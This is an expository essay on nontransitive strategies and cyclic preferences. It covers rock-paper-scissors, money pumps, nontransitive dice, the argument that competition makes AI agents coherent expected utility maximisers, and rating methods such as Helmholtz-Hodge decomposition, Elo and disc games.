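# Nontransitive Strategies and Red Queen Dynamics Among Adaptive Adversaries

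## What are nontransitive strategies, and why do they matter for coherence?

A set of strategies is nontransitive when it contains a cycle in which strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Sample Complexity of Identifying the Nonredundancy of Nontransitive Games in Dueling Bandits* (2025) treats that game as the simplest case and also describes certain collections of dice in which each die beats the next one two-thirds of the time. Some sets contain a cycle and still have one member that beats all the others, but rock-paper-scissors does not. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its strength depends on which strategies it faces.

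Researchers have looked for cycles like this in board games and video games, in the training of AI agents, among competing species and in financial markets. The cycles are of interest partly because rivals can keep adapting to one another without any of them gaining lasting ground. Biologists call that pattern Red Queen dynamics, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is.

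Nontransitive strategies also matter because of an argument from decision theory. Several writers on AI have argued that competition makes agents consistent. Adversaries exploit any inconsistency in an agent's choices, so inconsistent agents either lose out or correct themselves, and those that remain behave like expected utility maximisers. This argument assumes that competition eventually settles into a stable state, which may not happen when strategies beat one another in cycles.

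### Rock-paper-scissors as a game

A strategy is a complete plan for playing a contest. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, take a strategy for a game such as chess to be a rule that fixes a move for every position, and they count a trained neural network as a single strategy when it plays against other networks. A payoff matrix lists what each strategy earns against each of the others. In a symmetric zero-sum game both players choose from the same list and whatever one wins the other loses, so the entry for strategy *i* against strategy *j* is the negative of the entry for *j* against *i*, and every strategy earns 0 against itself. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the matrix for rock-paper-scissors shows what the row player earns:

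| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

One strategy beats another when its payoff against it is positive. When luck is involved, the payoff is an average, so beating an opponent means winning more than losing against it. This is a much weaker condition than dominating another strategy, which in game theory means doing better than that strategy against every opponent. If "A beats B" and "B beats C" always implied "A beats C", a player could rank the strategies from worst to best and pick the top one. The strategies in the matrix above can't be ranked this way.

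Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each plain, or pure, strategy. Its payoff is the average of the pure strategies' payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always playing rock earns 0, and always playing scissors loses 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response to this opponent, meaning a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the given play. Mixing cannot improve on it, because a mixture's payoff is an average of these three figures.

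The best response has a weakness of its own. Always playing paper loses every round to scissors, so an opponent who notices the habit will switch to scissors. The best response then becomes rock, which the opponent answers with paper, and the players keep cycling through the three moves even though each switch is correct against what the other is currently playing.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player and possibly mixed, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because for any pair of moves at least one player would do better by switching. *Evolutionary game theory in mixed strategies* (2020) gives its mixed equilibrium as playing each move one third of the time. Against a player who shows rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, rock earns *s* − *p*, paper earns *r* − *s*, and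 scissors earns *p* − *r*. Each side earns zero at equilibrium, because the payoffs sum to zero and either player can earn at least zero by copying the other's strategy. None of the three payoffs can therefore exceed zero, or the opponent would switch to that move. This means *s* ≤ *p* ≤ *r* ≤ *s*, so all three probabilities are equal. The three payoffs add up to zero for any *r*, *p* and *s*, so the equal mixture, which averages them, earns zero against every strategy.

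Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this kind of safety. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it, for two-player zero-sum games, as the value of the game (what a player earns at equilibrium) minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, so a strategy's exploitability is its average loss per round to the opponent best suited to beat it.

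| Strategy | Payoff against 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |
| Paper half the time, equal mixture otherwise | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Equal mixture | 0 | 0 |
| The opponent's own 50/25/25 mixture | 0 | 0.25 |

As a player moves from the equal mixture towards paper, each extra 0.01 a round gained from this opponent adds 0.04 to what a scissors player could win in return. The equal mixture cannot be beaten on average, but it only breaks even against any opponent, including one with an obvious bias towards rock. Saying that a cyclic game has "no best strategy" therefore means only that a safe strategy, which always exists but may be mixed, need not be the most profitable against the opponents actually present.

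### Expected utility, coherence and the money pump

Expected utility theory describes choice under uncertainty. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and the expected utility of an option is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay of 2017 for the website Arbital, uses fruit. Let an apple be worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, and let someone offer, in exchange for one apple, a coin flip that pays an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The flip is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so an agent with these values trades. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s which agents one can describe in this way. As *There are no coherence theorems* states the result, an agent's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

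- completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z;
- independence: mixing two gambles with the same third possibility, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged;
- continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble on X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

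An agent is coherent if its pattern of choices can be represented as maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function, whether or not the agent thinks in those terms. In the Arbital essay, a hospital administrator named Robert spends a limited budget to save as many lives as possible. Small complications aside, an observer of the options he accepts and rejects could describe him as paying up to some constant price per life, perhaps $500,000. Robert may never have thought of a price, and may find the idea offensive.

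An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has cyclic preferences, which violate the transitivity axiom. No three numbers can be ordered this way. The standard illustration of the harm is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that leave it with what it started with and less money. Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. The waiter then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom, both for free. The diner accepts both swaps and ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a stricter test, in which the agent knows beforehand what decisions it will face and still pays for something it could have kept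 for free. This excludes cases in which the agent simply did not know what was coming.

Writers use "exploit" for both money pumps and best responses, but the two cause different kinds of loss. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1 but may be perfectly coherent, for instance if they sincerely but mistakenly believe that everyone else plays scissors. The pizza diner loses by their own standards, and can see that the money went for nothing without changing any belief about the waiter.

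### The claim that competition produces coherence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early and influential version of this argument. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore drives in circles. He calls this a vulnerability, meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view, and argues that an agent without vulnerabilities must behave as an expected utility maximiser. In a March 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argues that adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take money from it, and that competing species have the same incentive towards one another. As a result, he says, economies and evolution both make agents more rational.

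Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes a more guarded claim. It predicts only that strong and general optimisation will remove the violations of coherence that take little enough computation for humans to foresee. The agent might still have violations too subtle for people to spot.

Omohundro argued that competition only puts pressure on behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting, and that evolution produces rationality only for situations that occur. His example is a bird, whose ancestors had never encountered car bumpers, that mistook its reflection in one for a competitor and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. He expected foresight to cover other situations, because an AI that can examine and modify itself would look for every possible vulnerability and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. His case thus relies on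 two separate mechanisms, competition and foresight, and cycles among strategies bear most directly on competition.

*AI prediction case study 5* argues that the pressure towards full rationality may be weak, because an agent that could be exploited in theory may suffer little exploitation in practice. Its example is that people fall for extended warranties but seldom lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems usually cited for this pressure shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing options that are worse by its own standards.

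Nontransitivity raises a different difficulty, which remains even if the pressure is strong. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes it in the training of game-playing agents. An agent that trains against itself grows steadily stronger when the game is close to transitive, but when strategies cycle, the aim of making agents stronger becomes unclear, because "against whom is unclear". The same problem arises if we expect adversaries to improve an agent by punishing its mistakes. A player who always chooses rock loses to a paper player and switches to scissors, loses to a rock player and switches to paper, then loses to a scissors player and switches back to rock. The adversaries punished each mistake and the player corrected it, yet the player ended with its original strategy. If every correction creates a new weakness, competition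 may continue forever without settling on any one kind of agent.

Whether this damages the claim depends on what competition was supposed to make converge. Competitive pressure might make agents' strategies, observed behaviour, decision procedures or goals converge, and some of these can converge without the others. The rock player above wanted to win throughout, and nothing in the example involves cyclic preferences.

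Strategies cycle in rock-paper-scissors, but not necessarily forever. Players could settle on choosing each move at random with equal probability. Their strategies would then have converged, even though their moves still varied from round to round.

We can observe an agent's behaviour only in situations that have come up, so two strategies that differ only in positions nobody ever reaches will look identical. An agent can likewise appear coherent only because no one has offered it the trades that would expose its incoherence. For example, Omohundro's bird must have seemed to defend its territory sensibly until it encountered the car.

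An agent's decision procedure is internal. Robert's spending would fit a constant price per life whether he multiplied out the figures or rearranged the options until he could find no way to save anyone else. Likewise, one player might reach the equal mixture by solving the equations and another by rolling a die out of habit. An adversary who sees only the moves can't reward one method over the other, except where they differ in speed, resource use or reliability.

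Money pumps put the least direct pressure on goals. The pizza diner can escape the pump by adopting any of the six strict orderings of the three toppings, and the waiter's trades don't favour any of them. Competition might still select among goals in some other way, for example if agents that want wealth accumulate more of it than agents that want pizza, but that separate claim needs its own evidence. Goals also don't have to change when strategies do. A gambler who cares only about winning can keep switching between rock, paper and scissors without changing that goal.

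## Does a cycle among strategies mean that anyone has cyclic preferences?

A cycle among strategies does not mean that anyone has cyclic preferences, and either kind of cycle can occur without the other. That A beats B is a fact about a contest, true even if nobody cares who wins, while a preference for A over B is a fact about an agent and need not involve a contest. The two kinds of cycle are easy to confuse because people who enter contests usually want to win.

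### Three sets of numbers

Let A = {2, 4, 9}, B = {1, 6, 8} and C = {3, 5, 7}. Two players each draw a number at random from their own set, and the higher number wins. Any two sets give nine equally likely pairings. A beats B in five of them, because 9 is higher than everything in B, and 2 and 4 are both higher than 1. B beats C in five, because 8 is higher than everything in C, and 6 is higher than 3 and 5. C beats A in five, because 3 is higher than 2, and 5 and 7 are both higher than 2 and 4. Each set adds up to 15, so all three have the same average. Writing each number on two faces of a cube turns the sets into nontransitive dice. The psychologist Alexander Poddiakov, in *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?*, describes the same kind of cycle with three sets of pencils, where the pencils in each set are longer than those in the next in 5 of 9 comparisons.

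Suppose a win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays nothing, and that both players may hold copies of the same set. The average payoff per round is then:

| Own set | Opponent holds A | Opponent holds B | Opponent holds C | Each equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1/9 | −1/9 | 0 |
| **B** | −1/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 0 |
| **C** | 1/9 | −1/9 | 0 | 0 |

An agent who knows that the opponent holds B ranks A over B over C. Against an opponent holding C the order is B, C, A, and against one holding A it is C, A, B. None of these orders contains a cycle. An agent who thinks the opponent is equally likely to hold each set has an expected payoff of zero from all three, so the agent is indifferent and will not pay to swap. Other beliefs change the expected payoffs, but each set still has a single expected payoff, so the agent can always rank the sets without a cycle. *Intransitivity in Theory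 and in the Real World* (Klimenko, 2015) proves the general version. Ranking options by their average result against a fixed group of opponents never produces a cycle, but if the options beat one another in a cycle, the order depends on the group chosen.

An agent gets into trouble if it takes "C beats A" to mean "C is worth paying to hold". If the opponent holds B throughout, such an agent, starting with B, pays a penny for A because A beats B, a penny for C because C beats A, and a penny for B because B beats C. It has then lost three pennies and holds the set it started with. The first swap improved its prospects by 1/9 a round, but the second cut them by 2/9.

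An agent can also prefer one option to another that usually beats it. The statistician Bradley Efron designed four dice, labelled here as W (4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0), X (3 on every face), Y (6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2) and Z (5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1). W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W, each two times in three. Now suppose an agent rolls one die with no opponent and receives a pound for every point. The dice average 2.67, 3, 3.33 and 3 points respectively, so the agent prefers X to W and Y to X, even though W usually beats X and X usually beats Y.

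### Cyclic preferences without a contest

Cycles can equally appear in one person's choices when nothing is competing with anything. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, take an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are imprecise, and so treats scores within three points of each other as equal and then picks the more experienced candidate. Someone with a score of 115 and seven years' experience wins over someone with 117 and three years, who wins over someone with 120 and none. The gap between 120 and 115 is too big to ignore, so the last candidate wins over the first. (The paper puts the threshold at "less than three" points, but its own numbers need a gap of exactly three to count as a tie.)

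The employer's rule combines several criteria with imperfect discrimination between similar cases, the two conditions that Klimenko holds responsible for most such cycles. He gives another example with several criteria, a safety manual under which a site manager should stay and lead if staff are not in danger, tackle the cause of an emergency actively, and evacuate if staff are in significant danger. By these rules, a manager facing a fire should prefer monitoring it to evacuating, and fighting it to monitoring it. But fighting the fire puts staff in danger, so the manager should also prefer evacuating to fighting it.

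Klimenko denies that cyclic preferences are irrational. Critics say that an agent with such preferences could never choose when all three options are available. He answers that a preference between two options applies only when those two are on offer. With three on offer, the agent can rank each by its average standing against the whole group. For options A, B and C in the table, A's 1/9 advantage over B disappears once C is available, and all three rank equally. He adds that cyclic choices can even be the best way to reach a goal, as in models of a cat that balances its diet by choosing among fish, meat and milk two at a time.

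This deals with the problem of choosing from three, but a money pump offers two options at a time. An employer who paid a small fee for each better candidate could still go through the same candidates repeatedly, unless he remembered the earlier offers and treated all three as one group. Bar-Hillel and Margalit defend the employer more modestly. They compare his rule to rounding in arithmetic, since it saves effort and causes mistakes only between nearly equal candidates. *An Example of a Choice Cycle due to Costly Information Processing* (1990) makes the related point that the effort of processing information may lead an otherwise ideal decision maker into a cycle. On this view the cycle results from using an easy rule, and the employer would be better off without it if he could avoid it with no extra effort.

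### Should choices among nontransitive dice be transitive?

Poddiakov objects to the usual practice of treating transitivity as a test of rationality. He quotes Steven Pinker's description of intransitivity as "the epitome of irrationality" and asks whether this applies to the mathematicians who study nontransitive dice. In a game that Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe, a player sees two sets, takes one and leaves the other to a rival. With the sets above, the player should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. An observer who saw only those choices would record a cycle. A player who learned that A beats B and B beats C, and then relied on transitivity to choose A over C, would win 4 rounds in 9 instead of 5.

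Poddiakov distinguishes situations by whether the relation among the options is transitive and whether people think it is. He says most experiments give people options with a natural order and look for mistaken cycles. Psychologists have hardly studied the reverse mistake, in which people assume an order that isn't there.

He also claims that among nontransitive options the money pump works against people who choose transitively, and that a player who keeps buying the next die can come out ahead. This is right if the opponent keeps switching too. Suppose the players stake £9 a round and a swap costs 50p. A player wins £1 a round on average with the set that beats the opponent's, and loses £1 a round with the set that loses to it. A player with B faces an opponent who takes A, and buys C. The opponent switches to B, so the player buys A, and when the opponent switches to C, the player buys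 B. The player is back to the original set and has spent £1.50 on swaps, but has played three rounds with expected winnings of £3. Had the player made the same three purchases before any round took place, the £1.50 would have been wasted. So a series of purchases that ends where it began is evidence of a money pump only if the agent gained nothing along the way.

The statistician Colin Blyth had raised the same issue in 1972 with a paradox about runners, which Bar-Hillel and Margalit discuss at length. In a version that uses his numbers, Ann always finishes in 3 minutes. Bea finishes in 1 minute with probability 0.4 and otherwise in 4, and Cal finishes in 2 minutes with probability 0.6 and otherwise in 5. Ann beats Bea with probability 0.6, Bea beats Cal with probability 0.64, and Cal beats Ann with probability 0.6. Someone betting on two-person races should therefore back Ann against Bea,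 Bea against Cal, and Cal against Ann. But in a three-way race, Bea wins with probability 0.4, Cal with 0.36 and Ann with 0.24, so the bettor should back Bea.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that nobody can pump money out of this bettor. If the bettor has money on Ann in a race against Bea, an offer to switch the bet to Cal for a fee is worthless, because Cal isn't running. If the offer changed the race too, the bettor might pay to move to the race between Bea and Cal, where a bet on Bea wins 64% of the time. The bettor would refuse every trade after that, because the races have a transitive order even though the runners do not.

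Blyth extended the argument to pies. Suppose a diner's enjoyment varies from day to day, so that apple pie is tastier than blueberry more often than not, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple. Blyth asked why the diner shouldn't prefer them in a cycle, since the preferred pie in each pair is the one more likely to please. Another statistician, John Pratt, replied that such cases discredit the diner's criterion, not transitivity. Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree with Blyth in principle, because people may maximise whatever they like, but doubt that anyone chooses pie this way. A bettor is rewarded for winning, whereas a diner has to eat the pie, and would probably rather have a delicious one that isn't the best on the tray than a horrible one that is. The runners example therefore justifies cyclic choices only for agents who care solely about coming out ahead in the comparison.

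Some people seem to choose as Blyth suggested. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler (2016) and Ganna Pogrebna offered people choices among simple lotteries and reported that a cycle can be the most common pattern of preference, even after considering explanations that combine transitive preferences with random error. These lotteries resemble the pies more than the runners, since people receive their own prize whether or not it is larger than what the other lottery would have paid. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum reanalysed the data and argued that a sceptic could still doubt whether they contained real evidence against transitivity. Chance alone can produce many cycles. *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) studies an agent who compares options by drawing once from each, and shows that three options form a cycle with probability at most 8/27.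 For the sets A, B and C, the probability is 7/27.

### Describing options together with their context

The best reply on behalf of transitivity generalises the point about races: an option should include everything that matters to the agent. In the two-set game, the player therefore chooses between "I hold A and my rival holds B" and "I hold B and my rival holds A", not between A and B alone. Described this way, the three choices involve six different options, three in which the player wins 5 rounds in 9 and three in which the player wins 4 in 9. The player always picks the better one, and one utility function (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) explains every choice.

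Winning can be cyclic even in chess, where luck plays no part. In *Intransitively Winning Chess Players' Positions*, Poddiakov (2022) constructed two arrangements of White's pieces (W1 and W2) and two of Black's (B1 and B2), then paired them on the board with White to move. W1 beats B1, B1 beats W2, W2 beats B2, and B2 beats W1. The arrangements therefore can't be scored so that the one with the higher score always wins. Poddiakov doesn't dispute that whole positions, with both sides' pieces on the board, can be ranked. He also notes that the cycle hardly matters in practice, since such chains do not arise in an ordinary game.

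This reply is too permissive. No option appears in more than one of the player's three choices, so those choices cannot form a cycle whatever the player does. A player who took the losing set every time would be just as consistent, since we could say they prefer to lose. The diner from the money pump could likewise say that a pineapple slice chosen over mushroom is a different option from one turned down for onion. If any difference in context makes a new option, then every agent is coherent, and the claim that competition makes agents coherent no longer rules anything out.

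Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest a limit, which is to ask whether the value of having an option really depends on what the agent gave up for it. For a bet on a race it plainly does. Regret is a harder case. They describe three gambles that each pay $100, $200 or $300, depending on which of three equally likely things happens:

| Gamble | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $100 | $200 | $300 |
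| **B** | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| **C** | $200 | $300 | $100 |

The gambles are equivalent on any standard theory, but A pays $100 more than B in two cases and $200 less in the other. Someone who would rather be slightly ahead in two cases than far ahead in one chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices are consistent if feelings of regret and rejoicing are part of the outcome. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) goes further, arguing that some intransitive preferences are themselves rational. His argument relies on differential utility functions being non-linear, which means roughly that the value of a difference between two options need not grow in proportion to its size.

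We can test whether a difference in context is real or an excuse by offering the agent the fuller options directly. A player who cares only about winning should be indifferent between holding A against B and holding C against A, and won't pay to exchange one for the other. The pizza diner would have to say that mushroom pizza after two swaps is worth a penny more than mushroom pizza without them, which few people would accept. The test doesn't work as well for regret, because nobody can give a person "gamble A, having turned down B" without first making that person turn down B. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suspect that preferences are never intransitive even when choices are, but they concede that they can't find out what someone prefers independently of what that person chooses. Poddiakov regards the distinction between preferences and choices as a device for saving the transitivity axiom from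 counterexamples. His criticism is strong against anyone who decides how to describe the options only after seeing the choices, but much weaker against someone who says beforehand that the player wants to win, since we can then predict which set the player will take from each pair and which fees the player will refuse.

### Majority votes

A group can have a cycle of its own even when all its members are coherent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine a buyer who knows nothing about computers and consults several consumer guides. Let three guides rank models A, B and C as follows:

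| Guide | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | A | B | C |
| **Second** | B | C | A |
| **Third** | C | A | B |

Two guides out of three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. This is the Condorcet paradox. The result of a series of votes then depends on their order. To make B win, a chairman can start with A against C, which C wins, and then put C against B.

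Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, point out that a person who compares risky options attribute by attribute can end up in a cycle, just as an electorate can. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three possible spouses, ranked on intelligence, looks and wealth as in the table above. Seventeen chose in a cycle, all in the direction that counting attributes predicts. The other 45 put the candidates in a consistent order, 21 of them in order of intelligence.

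Unlike the player with the three sets, a committee that acts on majority votes can lose money to a pump. Suppose its three members rank the models as the guides do, care far more about which computer they get than about small fees, and judge each offer without considering later ones. The committee owns B. The first and third members vote to pay for a swap to A, the second and third vote to pay for C, and the first and second vote to pay for B. The committee has its original computer and has paid three fees, although each swap gave the members who voted for it a computer they preferred. Bar-Hillel and Margalit doubt that societies have preferences at all and attribute the cycle to the voting rule. The committee still loses money, and making its members more coherent would not help because they are already coherent. They would have to change the rule, or anticipate the later offers and vote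 down the first.

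## How is a game split into a ranked part and a cyclic part?

In rock-paper-scissors, no move is stronger overall than any other. In most contests, though, some players are better than others, so results depend on both general strength and how particular styles match up. The Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition separates these two influences by giving each player a rating. The results that the ratings alone would produce are the ranked part of the game, and whatever is left over is the cyclic part. The name comes from a theorem in vector calculus that splits a flow into a part that runs downhill and a part that circulates.

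### Three players, step by step

Suppose A beats B in 95.3% of their games, B beats C in 88.1%, and A beats C in 73.1%. The first step turns these win rates into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of wins per loss. A wins about 20 games for each one it loses to B, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so A's log-odds against B are about 3. The log-odds are 2 for B against C and 1 for A against C. An even match has log-odds of 0, and swapping the players changes the sign, so B's log-odds against A are about −3.

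Taking logarithms lets us add advantages. If a single rating per player explained all the results, A's advantage over C would equal A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C, which is 3 + 2 = 5, but it is actually 1.

The second step gives each player the average of its row as a rating, counting 0 for a match against itself.

| | A | B | C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4/3 |
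| **B** | −3 | 0 | 2 | −1/3 |
| **C** | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The third step subtracts the difference in ratings from the log-odds of each match.

| Match | Log-odds | Rating difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A against B** | 3 | 5/3 | 4/3 |
| **B against C** | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| **C against A** | −1 | −7/3 | 4/3 |

The remainder is the same size in all three matches. It describes a game of rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 79% of the time. With three players, the remainder is always a single loop like this, with the same size in each match. With more players, there may be several overlapping loops of different sizes.

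The size of each part can be measured by the sum of its squares. The squared log-odds add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, the squared rating differences to 26/3, and the squared remainders to 16/3. The last two sums add up to 14 because the two parts are orthogonal (at right angles, so their squares add as in Pythagoras's theorem). The cyclic part is therefore 16/3 out of 14, or 38%. *Ranking football teams via the higher-order decomposition of performance networks* (2026) uses the same property for its index of inconsistency, which lies between 0 and 1.

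Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) prove in *The Network HHD* that any set of win rates splits into a ranked part and a cyclic part in exactly one way, provided no win is certain and the matches connect all the players. They explain that in the ranked part, nobody can profit by betting round a loop, because the results "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" are exactly as likely as the three opposite results. In the cyclic part, nobody can profit by backing a favourite, because each player is as likely to beat all its opponents as to lose to all of them. In the example, the loop of results is about 55 times as likely as its reverse, so the game is far from purely ranked.

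### A cyclic part without a cycle

Even so, the example contains no cycle, because A beats both B and C, and B beats C. The cyclic part favors C over A by 4/3, but A's rating is 7/3 higher than C's, so A still beats C. A cycle would appear only if the cyclic part favored C by more than 7/3.

Singh and Davidov (2024) also distinguish cyclicality from intransitivity in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*. A set of results can have a cyclic component and still be transitive. Strang and colleagues give an extreme case in which A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C 51% of the time. The ranking is A, then B, then C, but the cyclic part makes up 66% of the squared log-odds.

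A three-player game has no cycle if its cyclic share is below one third, and always has one if the share is above two thirds. At any share in between, the game may or may not contain a cycle. If the log-odds are 3 for A against B, 0.1 for B against C and −0.1 for A against C, the cyclic share is again 38%, but this time C narrowly beats A, so the game contains a cycle.

The cyclic share therefore measures how badly a single rating per player fits the results. In the first example, the ratings predict that A will beat C 91% of the time and that C will be A's easiest opponent. A actually wins only 73% of those games and beats B much more often.

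### Elo ratings and their limits

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, assumes that the cyclic part is zero. It predicts a match from the difference between the two players' ratings, and a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the result was a surprise. A game is called an Elo game if one rating per player can reproduce every win rate exactly. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that this is possible only when, for every three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. In rock-paper-scissors all three moves get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even chance in every match, even though paper always beats rock.

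Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo can also put players in the wrong order when there is no cycle. Suppose the best of three players wins 60% of games against each of the others, and the second beats the third 90% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. The best player averages 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 wins in two games and the second averages 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so Elo rates the second player higher. Averaging log-odds produces the same mistake here.

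If the results don't fit the model, the ratings also depend on who plays whom. In *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove that Elo has exactly one set of final ratings for any fixed pattern of matches connecting the players, but different patterns can produce different ratings. If A and B never meet in the three-player example, A's rating is 1 above C's and B's is 2 above C's. Elo therefore ranks B above A, although A would beat B 95% of the time.

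Copies of a player cause a similar distortion. Adding a second scissors player to the payoff matrix for rock-paper-scissors raises rock's average payoff from 0 to 1/4 and lowers paper's from 0 to −1/4, although nobody's play has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which rates each agent by its average payoff against an equilibrium mixture instead of against everyone equally. The two scissors players then share the probability that the single scissors player had, and rock's rating stays at 0.

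Elo can still predict results well despite these faults. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested its model on eight sets of results, including online chess, professional tennis and people's votes between chatbots, and rejected it for all eight. Yet in seven of them, the smallest prediction error came from Elo or a close relative that also gives each player one main rating, rather than from a system that can represent cycles. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, which had only 27 competitors, averaging more than 4,600 games each. Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's success mainly to sparse data, because a more flexible system needs more games per player to learn from. Rejecting Elo's model also doesn't show that these games contain cycles, because the model fails whenever log-odds don't add up, which can happen without cycles.

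### Missing games and luck

An incomplete set of results can hide a cyclic part. In *The Network HHD*, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each 99% of the time, and the other two pairs never play. A method that looks only for loops of three finds nothing, because no three players have all played each other. *The Network HHD* therefore counts loops of any length. If the matches contain no loop, as when A and B never met, ratings can fit any results perfectly, so the measured cyclic part is zero whatever the true one is. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests cannot detect anything in that case.

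Luck makes the cyclic part look larger than it is. Among 100 players there are 4,950 possible pairs, but the ratings provide only 99 independent numbers to fit them. The other 4,851 dimensions belong to the cyclic part. If all 100 players were equally good and every pair played the same number of games, chance alone would put about 98% of the squared log-odds there. Singh and Davidov's tests allow for this by comparing the remainder after fitting the ratings with what random variation would produce. When there are many players, the average squared remainder exceeds its true value by about the variance of a single result divided by the number of games per pair. Playing ten games per pair instead of one therefore cuts this excess to about a tenth.

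### Disc games

Ratings place players on a line, while a disc game places them on a plane, giving player *i* two coordinates, *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ. The log-odds of *i* beating *j* are *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ*u*ⱼ. This equals the product of the two players' distances from the centre, times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from *i* to *j*. A player is therefore favoured against everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and wins more often against them the farther either player is from the centre. Placing rock at 0°, scissors at 120° and paper at 240° gives rock-paper-scissors.

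Bertrand and colleagues prove that a disc game is either fully transitive or fully cyclic, meaning that one cycle runs through all the players. Which one it is depends on where the disc's centre lies relative to a rubber band stretched around the players. If the centre lies outside the band, all the players fit within half a turn, and their angles give their ranking. If it lies inside, each player beats the next one anticlockwise, all the way back to the first. The only exceptions occur when the centre lies exactly on the band, as when two players are directly opposite each other and tie.

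An Elo game is a disc game in which every player has *v* = 1, so the log-odds reduce to *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ. In any transitive disc game, a change of coordinates makes all the *v* values positive. Bertrand and colleagues then call *u*/*v* a player's strength and *v* the player's consistency. The stronger player is always the favourite, and the log-odds are the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies. A highly consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones.

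The three-player example fits this description exactly if A, B and C have strengths of 1, 0.4 and 0, and consistencies of 1, 5 and 1. The log-odds are 0.6 × 1 × 5 = 3 for A against B, 0.4 × 5 × 1 = 2 for B against C, and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 for A against C. The game is 38% cyclic under the Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition but entirely transitive under the disc method. In the disc model, A has only a small advantage over C because both have low consistency.

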